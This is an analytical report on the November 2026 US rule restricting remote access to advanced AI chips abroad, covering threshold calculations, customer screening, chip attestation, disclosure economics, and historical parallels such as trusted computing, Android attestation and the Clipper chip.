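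The rule also covers some tenants that have no Chinese owner. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), the preamble extends the rule to a tenant that trains AI models for a restricted company, takes part in training them, or provides models to one. A Berlin start-up might fall under the rule if it trained a model on rented chips in Norway and supplied it to a retailer in Shanghai. The operator renting out the chips could learn about the retailer only by asking.

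"Knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can also remove doubt by telling a company in writing that particular shipments need a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that these letters can cover specified items and named recipients, so BIS could single out one operator without changing the general rule.

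### The threshold in chips

The limit is 12 million *aggregate TPP*. TPP stands for total processing performance, which is BIS's measure of how fast a chip can calculate. If *M* is the chip's peak number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and *b* is the length in bits of the numbers it works on, then

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*

The factor of two is there because each step is a multiplication and an addition. An H100 can perform about 494.5 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but they are half as long, so the result is the same. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips concerned, and for H100s the limit works out at

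12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758.3

So 758 H100s fall just short of the limit and 759 exceed it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) uses a slightly higher TPP of 15,832, at which 758 exceed the limit. The difference hardly matters in practice, because H100s normally come in servers of eight, and on either figure 94 servers are below the limit and 95 are above it. The table gives the equivalent for other hardware, using National Law Review's figures for everything except the H100.

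| Hardware | TPP per unit | Smallest number above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 759 chips |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 chips |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 chips |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 chips |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 racks |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 racks |

This limit is low for a company that trains large models, but far above what a university group or a small business normally rents. The Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained the use of 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta. If those were B200s, they would total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. The 758 H100s would draw about half a megawatt, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers. In May 2025 BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, so the new rule can apply to much smaller sites.

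TPP measures speed, not the amount of work done. As the law firms describe the rule, a restricted company that rents 700 H100s all year stays below the limit, but one that rents 1,500 for a weekend exceeds it, despite using far fewer chip-hours. An operator therefore has to watch how many chips each tenant can use at once, which the tenant's monthly bill may not show.

### One tenant at two sites

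BIS counts *linked data centres* together, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a tenant's chips between them. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers sites whose network lets them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". Two buildings with the same owner but separate systems would presumably not count as linked.

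Suppose a neocloud has 1,000 H100s in Johor and another 1,000 in Bangkok, and a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 400 at each site. The subsidiary is renting 400 × 15,824 = 6,329,600 TPP per site, or 12,659,200 TPP in total. The table shows how the result changes with the arrangement.

| Arrangement | TPP that counts | Above the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| One tenant has 400 chips at each site, and the sites are linked | 12,659,200 | Yes |
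| One tenant has 400 chips at each site, and the sites are separate | 6,329,600 per site | No |
| One tenant has 400 chips in Johor and 350 in Bangkok, and the sites are linked | 11,868,000 | No |
| Two unrelated Chinese tenants have 400 chips each, and the sites are linked | 12,659,200 together, or 6,329,600 each | Unclear |

Lawyers disagree about whether an operator must combine the access of separate restricted customers into one total. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer considers the question unresolved. Katten advises operators to track computing power for each customer group, which suggests separate totals. But the rule refers to access for "companies" in the plural, so a cautious operator would use a single total. It might then refuse a second Chinese customer because of what the first one rents, even if both had answered every question.

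Staying below 12 million TPP isn't always enough, because BIS also relies on an older control, section 744.23(a)(3), which requires a licence for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a restricted country. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS's view that such exports include those for a company that remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. The tenant in the example uses 40% of each site. If Johor had only 700 chips, the tenant's 400 would be 57% of the site, and the older control could apply at little more than half the new limit.

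### When the use changes after delivery

Export rules normally apply when goods move. To cover chips that stay in their racks, BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one as an "in-country transfer", which requires authorisation. If the neocloud had lawfully bought its Johor chips for German customers, it would still need a licence to later rent 800 of them to a restricted company. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that the requirement applies to whoever has the equipment at the time, including a company that had no part in importing it.

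Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a supplier shipping without a licence must notify the buyer that it will have to obtain one for rentals above the limit to restricted companies. A buyer with this notice on file would struggle to claim later that it didn't know about the requirement.

Operators that already served restricted companies on this scale when the rule took effect have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. An application still pending then is not enough. The deadline applies to operators that provide a "significant volume of compute power", which BIS did not define but which appears to mean the 12 million limit. BIS reviews applications case by case and has not promised to decide within the 90 days. If it has not decided by the deadline, a careful operator would have to suspend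 the tenant, even if the operator and tenant had both cooperated fully.

### Five countries and a few exemptions

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries, whatever the chips are for. BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. According to the National Law Review (2026), BIS will take into account each country's export controls and how well it cooperates on enforcement. Holland & Knight also reports a new requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies, but several other law firms' summaries don't mention this requirement.

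The five-country requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The exporter must instead send BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parents, the destination, and the model, quantity and TPP of the chips. This gives US cloud companies an advantage in Malaysia, since they can add chips without waiting for a licence. They still have to know their tenants, because section 744.24 has no exception for US companies that run data centres abroad. Operators also can't avoid the rule by buying servers from a foreign assembler, since the chips inside remain subject to it.

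Section 744.24 does not cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips in them were never exported. Under National Law Review's reading of the text, a Chinese company that would need a licence to rent 800 H100s in Johor could rent the same number in Texas without triggering this rule, though other restrictions might still apply.

Another exemption covers commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, such as the next video on a social media site. The tenant must use the chips for nothing else, and the supplier has to report the arrangement to BIS. A system that generates text or images doesn't qualify. Workload classification could help enforce these limits by flagging a supposed recommender whose readings look like language model training. Operators should be careful about relying on the exemption, because Katten points out that it contradicts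 the preamble, under which operators serving recommender systems may continue for 90 days and then need a licence.

### How one tenant's silence can stop a shipment

Suppose the neocloud in Johor orders 500 more servers, and one of its current tenants rents 1,200 H100s, or about 19 million TPP. The tenant is a holding company in Singapore that won't name its owners because it has promised its investors confidentiality. It has no ties to China, but the operator can't know that.

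The supplier asks the operator how it screens its customers. BIS expects the supplier to obtain and be able to produce this information, including whether the screening covers direct and indirect ownership or control by anyone in a restricted country. The operator can describe its procedure, but it has to admit that its largest tenant did not answer. If a data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, BIS treats this as a red flag and presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the flag before going ahead.

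The supplier could ask for an independent auditor to see the names of the tenant's owners and report only that none is restricted. It could also apply to BIS for a licence, which it needs anyway because the servers are going to Malaysia, but the same gap in the operator's records would be an obstacle there too. If the supplier doesn't want to wait, it can sell the servers to someone else.

The operator could instead limit the tenant to 750 H100s, which is below the 12 million limit regardless of who owns the tenant. The supplier might accept this as enough information, provided the tenant doesn't use more than half the site. This works less well if the operator has several tenants whose owners it doesn't know. Eight of them with 100 chips each could together exceed the limit, if BIS adds up separate customers' chips and all eight turn out to be restricted. The operator would have to decide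 how much of its capacity to rent to such tenants.

The operator's simplest option is to close the tenant's account. The 500 servers contain 4,000 chips, more than three times as many as the tenant rents, and the delay also affects other tenants who are waiting for capacity. In their accounts of the rule, the law firms mention no penalty for a tenant that keeps its ownership secret and no order to turn off the chips it uses. The tenant is excluded from the market because the operator's own supply is at risk.

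Katten advises operators to prepare for this in their contracts by screening owners, having tenants state what they will use the chips for, prohibiting resale to restricted companies, and reserving the right to audit, suspend or terminate. It also advises lenders to treat export-control breaches as loan defaults. A neocloud that has borrowed to buy its chips might therefore have to drop a tenant to keep its loan, even if it needed no new chips.

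Most small tenants are unlikely to matter to a supplier. A student who rents eight H100s has access to about 1% of the limit. But operators may find it easier to ask everyone the same questions than to keep a separate procedure for large accounts. The student would then also lose access by refusing to answer.

A tenant that really is Chinese-owned may be turned away even if it answers honestly. Above the limit, its operator needs a licence that BIS may refuse, and below it, many operators may not want the extra paperwork. The tenant therefore has a reason to hide its ownership that the confidential investors in Singapore don't have, but the operator can't tell the two apart.

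### Earlier proposals to identify customers

An earlier US proposal gave tenants more intermediate steps. An executive order of January 2021 told the Commerce Department to require US cloud providers to verify their foreign customers, and the department proposed rules three years later. According to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Proposes Rule On IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024), providers would have collected customers' names, addresses, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and internet addresses. They would also have had to report large AI training runs that might enable malicious cyber activity.

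Under the 2024 proposal, providers would have needed a written programme for customers whose identity they couldn't establish, setting out when they would refuse the account, open a restricted one while they checked further, monitor the account more closely or close it. The November 2026 rule, as the law firms describe it, specifies no such steps for tenants. An operator may still offer a restricted account, but the tenant has no right to one. The 2024 proposal was also narrower, covering only US providers and their foreign resellers, so it would not have applied to a Malaysian neocloud that resold no US service.

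BIS had also begun to attach customer checks to individual licences. Its rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026) set conditions for certain chip exports to China, including that the recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The November rule extends such checks well beyond buyers in China.

### Joining the customer check to the chip

Checking who owns a customer is separate from attesting a chip, and relies on company registers, passports and contracts. An operator could know exactly who all its tenants are while some of its chips sat in a warehouse in Shanghai. BIS's remote-access rule doesn't require attestation.

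Joining the two would make an operator's figures harder to falsify. In attestation, the chip signs a fresh number *n* that the verifier sends it. The verifier could compute this number from a random number *r* and a short rental record *R*, which gives the tenant's account number and the start of the rental:

*n* = hash(*r*, *R*)

The chip would then sign *n* as usual, with no hardware change. This would tie a genuine chip to one rental record, and the verifier could add up the TPP of all the chips under the same account. In the Johor and Bangkok example, it would find 800 H100s under one account across both sites. The operator could keep the tenant's name in its own files and show it only to an auditor.

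The signature would prove that a real chip was tied to the record, but not that the record was true. An operator could enter a false account number, and a tenant could sublet its chips. Having the tenant sign the record with its own verified key would make it harder to enter a false account number, because the operator would need an accomplice. Detecting subletting would still require questions about the tenant's customers. The scheme would therefore be most useful for counting a restricted company's usage, which the operator has a clear incentive to understate.

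### Whether BIS may regulate rented computing

For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity over a network, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It gave this advice in January 2009 and, Legal 500 reports, reaffirmed it in 2014. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes one exception that would have let each buyer receive 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance) a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds it.

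National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster* (2025) concluded that once the AI Diffusion Rule was rescinded, no US export control would restrict renting out computing power. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) describes guidance from the same month, in which BIS called it a red flag if a cloud provider trained models for Chinese companies. But BIS was concerned there about weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, not about rental itself.

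BIS now says the older control has covered majority remote users all along. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates that control to 17 November 2023. BIS encourages companies that violated it to report themselves, including those that took "for an entity" to mean only the company receiving the chips. BIS's position seems unfair to operators that relied on its published advice about cloud services, and National Law Review ridicules BIS's claim at length.

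In the rule, BIS defends the new control as "a logical extension of existing controls" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). This defence is fairly strong for the duty on exporters, because they are still shipping chips and export rules have long depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. It is weaker for an operator whose chips never move, because calling a new rental contract a "transfer" of the chip means treating a change of user as a handover of the hardware. The defence looks weakest for the 90-day requirement because, as WilmerHale observes, BIS doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

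BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act is also evidence that the agency lacks authority over foreigners' remote access to controlled items. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says the act would expand BIS's authority to regulate that access. BIS may have wanted the act only to settle a doubt, so its support doesn't prove that it lacks the power, but it does show that the agency saw a risk. WilmerHale also reports a split within the government over whether to issue the rule, which the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote.

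A tenant that has lost its account would gain little from a ruling that BIS can't regulate operators directly. The duty on exporters could remain in force, and the neocloud would still have to answer its supplier's questions to get more chips. Even if a court struck down the whole rule, Nvidia could keep requiring the same answers as a condition of sale.

Congress could settle the matter but hasn't yet. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act, but it has not become law, and it isn't among the three chip bills that Eastland reports are in the defence package. If the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it, supporters will have to reintroduce it in January. The AI Overwatch Act is in the package, but its ban on selling Blackwell-class chips to China would not by itself stop a Chinese company from renting them in Malaysia. The final text is not yet public, so it is uncertain whether the act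 will also give BIS clear authority over remote access.

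## How an optional check becomes a condition of access

The November 2026 rule on remote access makes a data centre's failure to answer questions a red flag for its chip supplier. A supplier could reach the same conclusion without any rule, because customers that stay silent look suspicious once most honest customers have proved their honesty.

### Why silence becomes evidence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981. Suppose sellers can't lie about the quality of their goods but can keep quiet about it, and buyers assume a silent seller's goods are average. Sellers with the best goods lose by staying silent, so they disclose. That lowers the average among the rest, and the best of those now have a reason to disclose too. Economists call this unravelling, and it ends with only the worst sellers silent. According to *False Modesty*,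 a paper on when to disclose good news, the classic result is that sellers must disclose even bad news, or buyers will suspect worse.

Suppose there are 100 operators and 10 of them divert chips. Honest operators can prove where their chips are, and diverters can't. If *a* honest operators have attested, the share of diverters among the silent ones is

10 / (100 − *a*)

| Honest operators that have attested | Honest operators still silent | Diverters | Diverters' share of the silent group |
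|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 80 | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 100% |

A supplier that accepts up to a 25% risk that a buyer is a diverter will sell to silent operators after 50 honest ones have attested, but not after 80 have. It stops selling to them at the 61st attestation, when 10 of the 39 silent operators, or 26%, are diverters. It then turns away 29 honest operators, though neither their behavior nor its limit has changed.

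The rising share also pushes more operators to attest. Suppose the supplier charges silent customers for the risk, and a diverted order costs it $1 million in fines and legal fees. At the start a fair surcharge is 10% of that, or $100,000, so any honest operator that can attest for less will do so. If 50 do, the surcharge rises to $200,000, which may persuade another 30 and raise it to $500,000. Each operator that accepts the check makes refusal more expensive for the others, even though the check is still optional.

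The result is worse for honest operators if some diverters can cheat. Suppose four of the ten diverters defeat the check. After 80 honest operators have attested, the silent group consists of ten honest operators and six diverters, so the chance that a silent operator is a diverter is 37.5%. The supplier refuses all 16 and keeps selling to the four diverters that cheated.

### When silence proves little

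In practice, sellers often don't disclose quality. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a review of research on healthcare, education and finance, examines why unravelling fails and whether governments should then require disclosure.

Cost is one reason an honest operator might not attest. In the example, the last ten honest operators will stay silent if attesting costs them more than $500,000. Installing a monitoring program costs far less, but an operator that has promised its tenants secrecy may lose their business if it sends readings to Nvidia.

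Some other operators can't attest at all, such as those that own only H100s, which Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest. Failing to attest is evidence against an operator only if it could have attested, so a careful supplier would judge these operators separately, which it can do if it knows which chips it sold to whom. Suppose the last ten honest operators and three of the diverters own only H100s. The risk in that group is 3 in 13, or 23%, which is within the supplier's limit, while the seven operators that have newer chips but don't attest are all diverters.

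The argument also fails if buyers don't care whether an operator's chips are where they should be, and a tenant looking for the cheapest chip-hours may never ask. Chip suppliers do care, because they bear the legal risk, so an operator that stays silent about location is more likely to lose deliveries than customers. But if a rival supplier doesn't ask about location, an operator refused by the first supplier can buy from the rival, and the first loses the sale.

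Uncertainty about what an audience wants can also make silence the safest choice, according to *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018). Some of a neocloud's tenants might welcome US verification while others fear US monitoring, and attesting could drive the second group away. The paper also cites a finding that the highest-rated restaurants don't disclose their hygiene ratings, while slightly lower-rated ones do, to stand out from those below them. A company with Amazon's reputation might likewise feel no need to prove where its chips are.

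### The dispute over trusted computing

Critics of the trusted platform module (TPM), an earlier security chip, warned about this kind of pressure more than twenty years ago. The Trusted Computing Group, whose members included Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD, wanted to put a TPM in every PC. A TPM stores hashes of the software a computer loads and can sign a report of them for a remote party, much as an AI chip does when it attests.

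David Safford of IBM Research made the security case in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002). He explained that the chip creates private keys which never leave it unencrypted, so a virus can't steal them. It can also seal encrypted files so that they open only if the computer has started with unaltered software. Safford stressed that the chip can't stop any program from running and that the owner can switch it off. Its designers meant it to protect the owner's data from outsiders and had not tried to make it secure against the owner.

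In *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson agreed that owners could turn the system off, but argued that the chip would then withhold the keys they needed to open files or use their bank accounts. By 2008, he wrote, the costs of switching it off might be "simply intolerable". He expected much of the pressure to keep it on to come from lock-in. For example, a law firm that had received protected documents from a thousand clients would need permission from each of them before it could move the files to a rival's software.

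Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, focused on remote attestation. At the time, people whose bank required Microsoft's browser could set another browser to identify itself as Microsoft's, and the bank couldn't tell. Attestation would let the bank detect this. Developers replied that attestation was optional, but Schoen (2003) answered in *Trusted Computing* that websites could turn away anyone who declined, which would put users under enormous pressure to attest. He applied the disclosure argument to PCs in a shorter article, *Give TCPA an Owner Override*, writing that a website demanding attestation would get either the whole truth or a "highly suspicious 'No Comment'".

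Schoen proposed an *owner override*, which would let an owner sitting at the computer tell the TPM to sign a report containing hashes of the owner's choice instead of the real ones. A virus couldn't do this, so a bank could still detect software that had changed without the owner's knowledge. But the bank could no longer use attestation to dictate which browser its customers ran. Schoen accepted that the override would rule out some uses, such as stopping cheats in online games or trusting calculations done on a stranger's computer.

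A contribution published by Stanford CIS (2003), a law school centre on internet policy, compared the override with a legal rule against misusing attestation results. It suggested that lawyers might prefer the rule and technologists the override, without choosing between them. According to Schoen, the companies behind the chip resisted his override proposal.

The override would defeat the purpose of checking AI chips. An operator that had moved its chips to Shanghai could sign a report saying that they ran approved firmware even if they didn't, so no verifier could rely on a location check on them. The override would also damage confidential computing, because tenants need to check on the operator, and the operator is the owner who controls the override. A legal limit on what suppliers may do with the results doesn't have these problems.

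### Windows 11 and online games

Anderson's date was wrong for PCs, since in 2008 people could still bank online from a computer with no working TPM. The chip became a condition of access only in October 2021, when Microsoft released Windows 11 and required TPM 2.0, the current version of the standard. The installer checks that the chip is present, which is a much weaker requirement than a signed report to a remote party.

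A PC that failed the check kept running Windows 10, so its owner lost nothing at first by refusing. But Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, and owners then depended on a temporary programme of extended security updates. This resembles supply exclusion, since the machine still works but its owner no longer gets regular fixes. Microsoft kept the requirement, though it documented a way to install Windows 11 on some PCs with an older TPM, without promising them updates.

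Some game companies have made the chip a condition of play. Riot Games requires TPM 2.0 to play its shooter *Valorant* on Windows 11. A player who refuses loses access to the game but to nothing else on the computer. Schoen conceded that his override would prevent this use of the chip, which many players want because cheating spoils the game for everyone else. The check mostly benefits other players, just as a location check on AI chips mostly benefits people other than the operator.

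### Phones with unofficial operating systems

Attestation has gone further on phones. Google's Play Integrity service, which replaced SafetyNet, lets an app check whether it is running on a certified Android device, and Google recommends that developers use it before sensitive actions such as payments. MacDonald (2026) cites Google's suggestion that apps using Play Integrity features have 80% less unauthorised use. That figure comes from Google's messages to developers and doesn't measure how many honest users the apps turned away.

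GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for privacy and security, fails most parts of the check that matter to apps. IlSoftware.it's *GrapheneOS rompe il muro delle banche* explains that a recent phone needs a locked bootloader, which blocks unauthorised changes to the system, and a manufacturer-certified version of Android to pass. GrapheneOS can meet the first condition but not the second. In 2024 its users found that Authy, an app for logging in securely, had begun to enforce the check and no longer worked properly. Google had already blocked some text messaging on unofficial systems, supposedly to stop spam.

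Shawn Willden, a Google engineer who works on Android's hardware security, defended the policy: "If it's not an official OS, we have to assume it's bad." According to Android Authority's *Sorry, custom ROM fans*, he added that his team liked the idea of certifying good unofficial systems, but that too few people used them to justify the work. Google's engineers therefore knew that the check excluded some sound phones, but they left it unchanged.

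App developers decide for themselves whether to require phones to pass the check, so what users lose by refusing varies. Google's own payment app, Google Wallet, doesn't work on GrapheneOS. Punto Informatico's *GrapheneOS* lists substitutes for contactless payment, such as PayPal in Germany and MobilePay in parts of Scandinavia, though some users report that one of them, Curve Pay, has stopped working. The project itself estimates that about 90% of banking apps run on GrapheneOS. Most users lose access to certain apps, but their phones still work.

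Users have changed the outcome in a few cases. Android phones can also sign a report directly in hardware, without Google's service, and the report includes a fingerprint of the key that signed the operating system. The GrapheneOS *Attestation compatibility guide* shows developers how to accept the project's fingerprints alongside those of certified systems, and it urges users to email developers and leave reviews. IlSoftware.it reports that six to eight banking companies have since changed about 12 apps to accept GrapheneOS. The banks didn't have to lower their standards to let these users in, because they could check the hardware report instead.

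A second group, made up of several makers of Google-free phones and systems, including Volla and Murena, wants to build a rival to Google's service. They plan to certify each other's devices under a scheme called UnifiedAttestation. *Banking, Wallet and NFC payment* (Johannsen, 2026) reports that the work had only just begun in March 2026 and had no public timetable. Android Authority's *No banking apps on your custom ROM?* reports that GrapheneOS's developers oppose the scheme, objecting that these companies would approve their own products and exclude others, as the developers accuse Google of doing.

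GrapheneOS also claims that Google's check has little to do with security, since it lets Google Wallet run on phones that haven't had a security update in over a decade. The project has an interest in the dispute, but its main point is sound. The check shows that Google or a manufacturer has approved a system, and a phone can be secure without that approval.

### Google's plan for the web

In April 2023 Wiser, Benko and two other Google engineers proposed a similar check for web browsers in their *Web Environment Integrity Explainer*. A website would be able to ask for a signed token indicating whether the visitor's device was trustworthy. The token would usually come from the operating system, and the website would decide how to use it. The engineers wanted to help websites detect bots, fake accounts and cheating without collecting data that identified each visitor.

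Wiser and colleagues also saw that websites might shut out browsers that couldn't attest, and they considered a safeguard called a *holdback*. For a small share of visitors to each site, the device would act for some time as if it couldn't attest. Websites would then have a reason to keep serving visitors whose devices didn't attest, because refusing them all would turn away some legitimate ones. But bots could hide among those visitors, and Wiser and colleagues acknowledged that some important uses needed attestation every time.

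A holdback would probably not protect chip operators. Suppose a verifier randomly suppressed a tenth of the valid reports from honest operators each week. An honest operator would have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing silent for four weeks in a row, while a diverter would appear silent every week. Suppressing the same operators' reports for months would hide the difference better, but a supplier with a few hundred large customers could just phone them.

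In May 2023, Google announced that it planned to build a prototype of Web Environment Integrity. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and Brave, another browser company, objected, according to Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web*. EFF's *WEI?* warned that some websites would block everyone without an "approved" system and browser. In September, the Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the development of internet standards, issued a statement on the proposal's risks. The IAB (2023) considered attestation valuable for services that deliberately restrict access but inappropriate for openly accessible ones. It wanted any open service that used attestation to have a fallback for people who can't attest.

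On 2 November 2023, Google (2023) announced that its Chrome team had dropped the proposal. It planned a narrower test for video and audio embedded in Android apps. The critics had opposed the plan before any website depended on it or anyone had lost access to anything. They included companies that make their own browsers, whose cooperation a web standard needs.

Their success was limited. Apple had introduced tokens in 2022 that let its devices vouch for their users, and Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) warns that wide use of them would tie web access to expensive hardware from a few companies. In May 2026 Google changed reCAPTCHA, its test for telling people from bots. According to Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026), when the new version asks an Android user to scan a QR code, phones without Google's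 Play Services software fail by default. heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* notes that the codes replace picture puzzles only in certain cases. Still, a website that uses reCAPTCHA could now turn away some phones without having chosen an attestation policy.

Mozilla has proposed a narrower check. Websites mainly want to stop one person from posing as many, and they don't need to know what software a visitor runs to do that. A company that already knows the visitor, such as a VPN provider with paying subscribers, would issue anonymous tokens that let the website limit each visitor's activity. Visitors without a token would face the same puzzles or logins as today. Mozilla has yet to work out many of the details.

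### The Clipper chip

The National Security Agency developed the Clipper chip in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while letting the authorities decrypt them. The US government promoted the chip without requiring private buyers to use it, and failed to make it the norm. Buyers lost almost nothing by refusing it, because they could use a phone without the chip or choose other encryption.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a serious flaw in the Clipper chip that let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Chip Security Act, wrongly describes the flaw as allowing unauthorised access through the backdoor. The Center also says that only one commercial phone ever included the chip and that political support disappeared.

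Buyers defeated Clipper, and the disclosure argument helps explain how. Hardly anyone had the chip, so nobody could treat its absence as a sign of guilt. Honest buyers also had a good reason to avoid it, since it exposed their calls. A location check burdens an honest operator much less, so a general refusal is harder to sustain.

### How far the comparison holds for AI chips

GrapheneOS is the closest parallel. An operator whose older chips can't attest may be honest and still look as if it is diverting chips, and Nvidia may not find it worthwhile to create a separate procedure for a small neocloud. The banks' experience suggests that such an operator should offer another form of proof rather than argue that it needs none.

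Chip suppliers have less excuse than Google for excluding people by mistake, because a supplier can send an inspector to 20 silent operators and find out which ten are honest. Google can't interview everyone who installs an unofficial system. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would also accept audits and certified inventories, the kind of fallback the IAB wanted for the web.

In other ways operators are in a weaker position than phone or PC owners. Export controls treat a chip's owner as a possible smuggler, and controlled chips resemble the restricted services for which the IAB accepts attestation. Operators also have less time to adapt. The TPM became a Windows requirement 21 years after its first specification was published, whereas Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence went from optional to required for some providers in under a year. The supplier is also under legal pressure, which adds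 to its own caution. Google could drop its web proposal when critics objected, but Nvidia can't drop the November rule, which counts missing answers against a data centre no matter how few other data centres have given them.

Operators would also find it hard to resist together. In the example, the supplier keeps serving silent customers as long as at least 30 honest operators stay silent, because diverters then make up no more than a quarter of the group. But each of the 30 could avoid the surcharge by attesting, and might win customers from the other 29. If all 30 stayed silent, they would protect their own privacy, and the ten diverters would keep receiving chips.

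## What a user who refuses can do instead, and what it costs

An operator that refuses a check its rivals accept can keep its existing chips or buy from a company other than Nvidia, and a tenant can look for another provider. Some of these options avoid only Nvidia's own requirement. The table shows which rules would still apply. It uses the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act because the final wording is not yet public.

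| Alternative | Chip Security Act (June text) | Remote-access rule | Nvidia's requirement for neoclouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep chips already installed abroad | Apparently doesn't apply until someone moves or sells them | Applies if restricted companies rent enough of them | Probably applies |
| Buy AMD chips for use abroad | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Rent a US cloud company's own chips | Applies abroad, not in the United States | Applies abroad, not in the United States | Doesn't apply |
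| Buy Chinese chips | Doesn't apply in practice | Doesn't apply in practice | Doesn't apply |
| Rent Nvidia chips in the United States | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Use fewer chips | Applies to any number of exported chips | Doesn't apply to small tenants | Applies |

### Keeping older chips

An operator that already has the chips it needs loses least by refusing, and in 2026 old chips have held their value unusually well. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found that H100 rents had risen 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. Every chip model the firm tracked rented for 9% to 143% more than it would have if its value had declined evenly over six years.

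Newer chips are only slightly cheaper to rent for the same amount of computing. The neocloud Nebius has charged $4.50 an hour for an H100 and $8.50 for a B200 since 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026). A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by TPP, the measure of speed that BIS uses, so a tenant pays $3.74 on a B200 for the computing that an H100 does in an hour. An operator with H100s could match that by cutting its price by 17%.

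That comparison uses peak speed and ignores memory, which limits the size of model a chip can hold. A developer of very large models may not want H100s, however cheap they are. An operator can therefore rely on old chips for years if its tenants run modest models, but only for months if they expect each new generation of chips.

### Other US chips

AMD, Nvidia's main US competitor, sells the MI325X, which is about a third faster than an H100 by TPP and has 256 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. Renting an MI325X for up to $5.95 an hour would cost no more per unit of peak speed than renting an H100 from Nebius.

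The software is the harder part, because many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system. AMD's equivalent, ROCm, runs common frameworks such as PyTorch, so a tenant with ordinary code may have little to change. But a tenant that has written its own low-level CUDA routines would have to rewrite and test them.

An operator that objects to sending readings to Nvidia can avoid Fleet Intelligence by buying from AMD. AMD's chips would still fall under the law, because BIS classifies chips by performance regardless of who designed them. Once the act took effect, switching would not help an operator that objects to location checks in general.

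Google and Amazon also design AI chips, the TPU and Trainium, and rent them out through their clouds. A tenant that uses them avoids Nvidia but has to adapt its code to Google's or Amazon's software, which makes it harder to leave later. Large clouds also tend to be expensive. IntuitionLabs' *cloud gpu rental prices comparison*, a company blog, cites a median price of $7.89 an hour for an H100 on the largest clouds and $4.17 on specialised ones, though Google and Amazon market their own chips as cheaper than Nvidia's. Both companies still have to know who their large tenants abroad are, so their chips don't help a tenant that wants to hide its owners.

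### Chinese accelerators

In September 2026 owners in China were asking 66,000 yuan a month (about $9,900) for a server with Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 87,000 yuan for an H100 server, according to Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 long-term contract at 87,000, 910C first quoted at 66,000*. The 910C is listed as "752T", presumably 752 trillion operations a second per chip, compared with about 989 trillion for an H100. If both servers have eight chips, the Huawei server offers 76% of the speed for 76% of the rent, so tenants get no discount for having to change their software.

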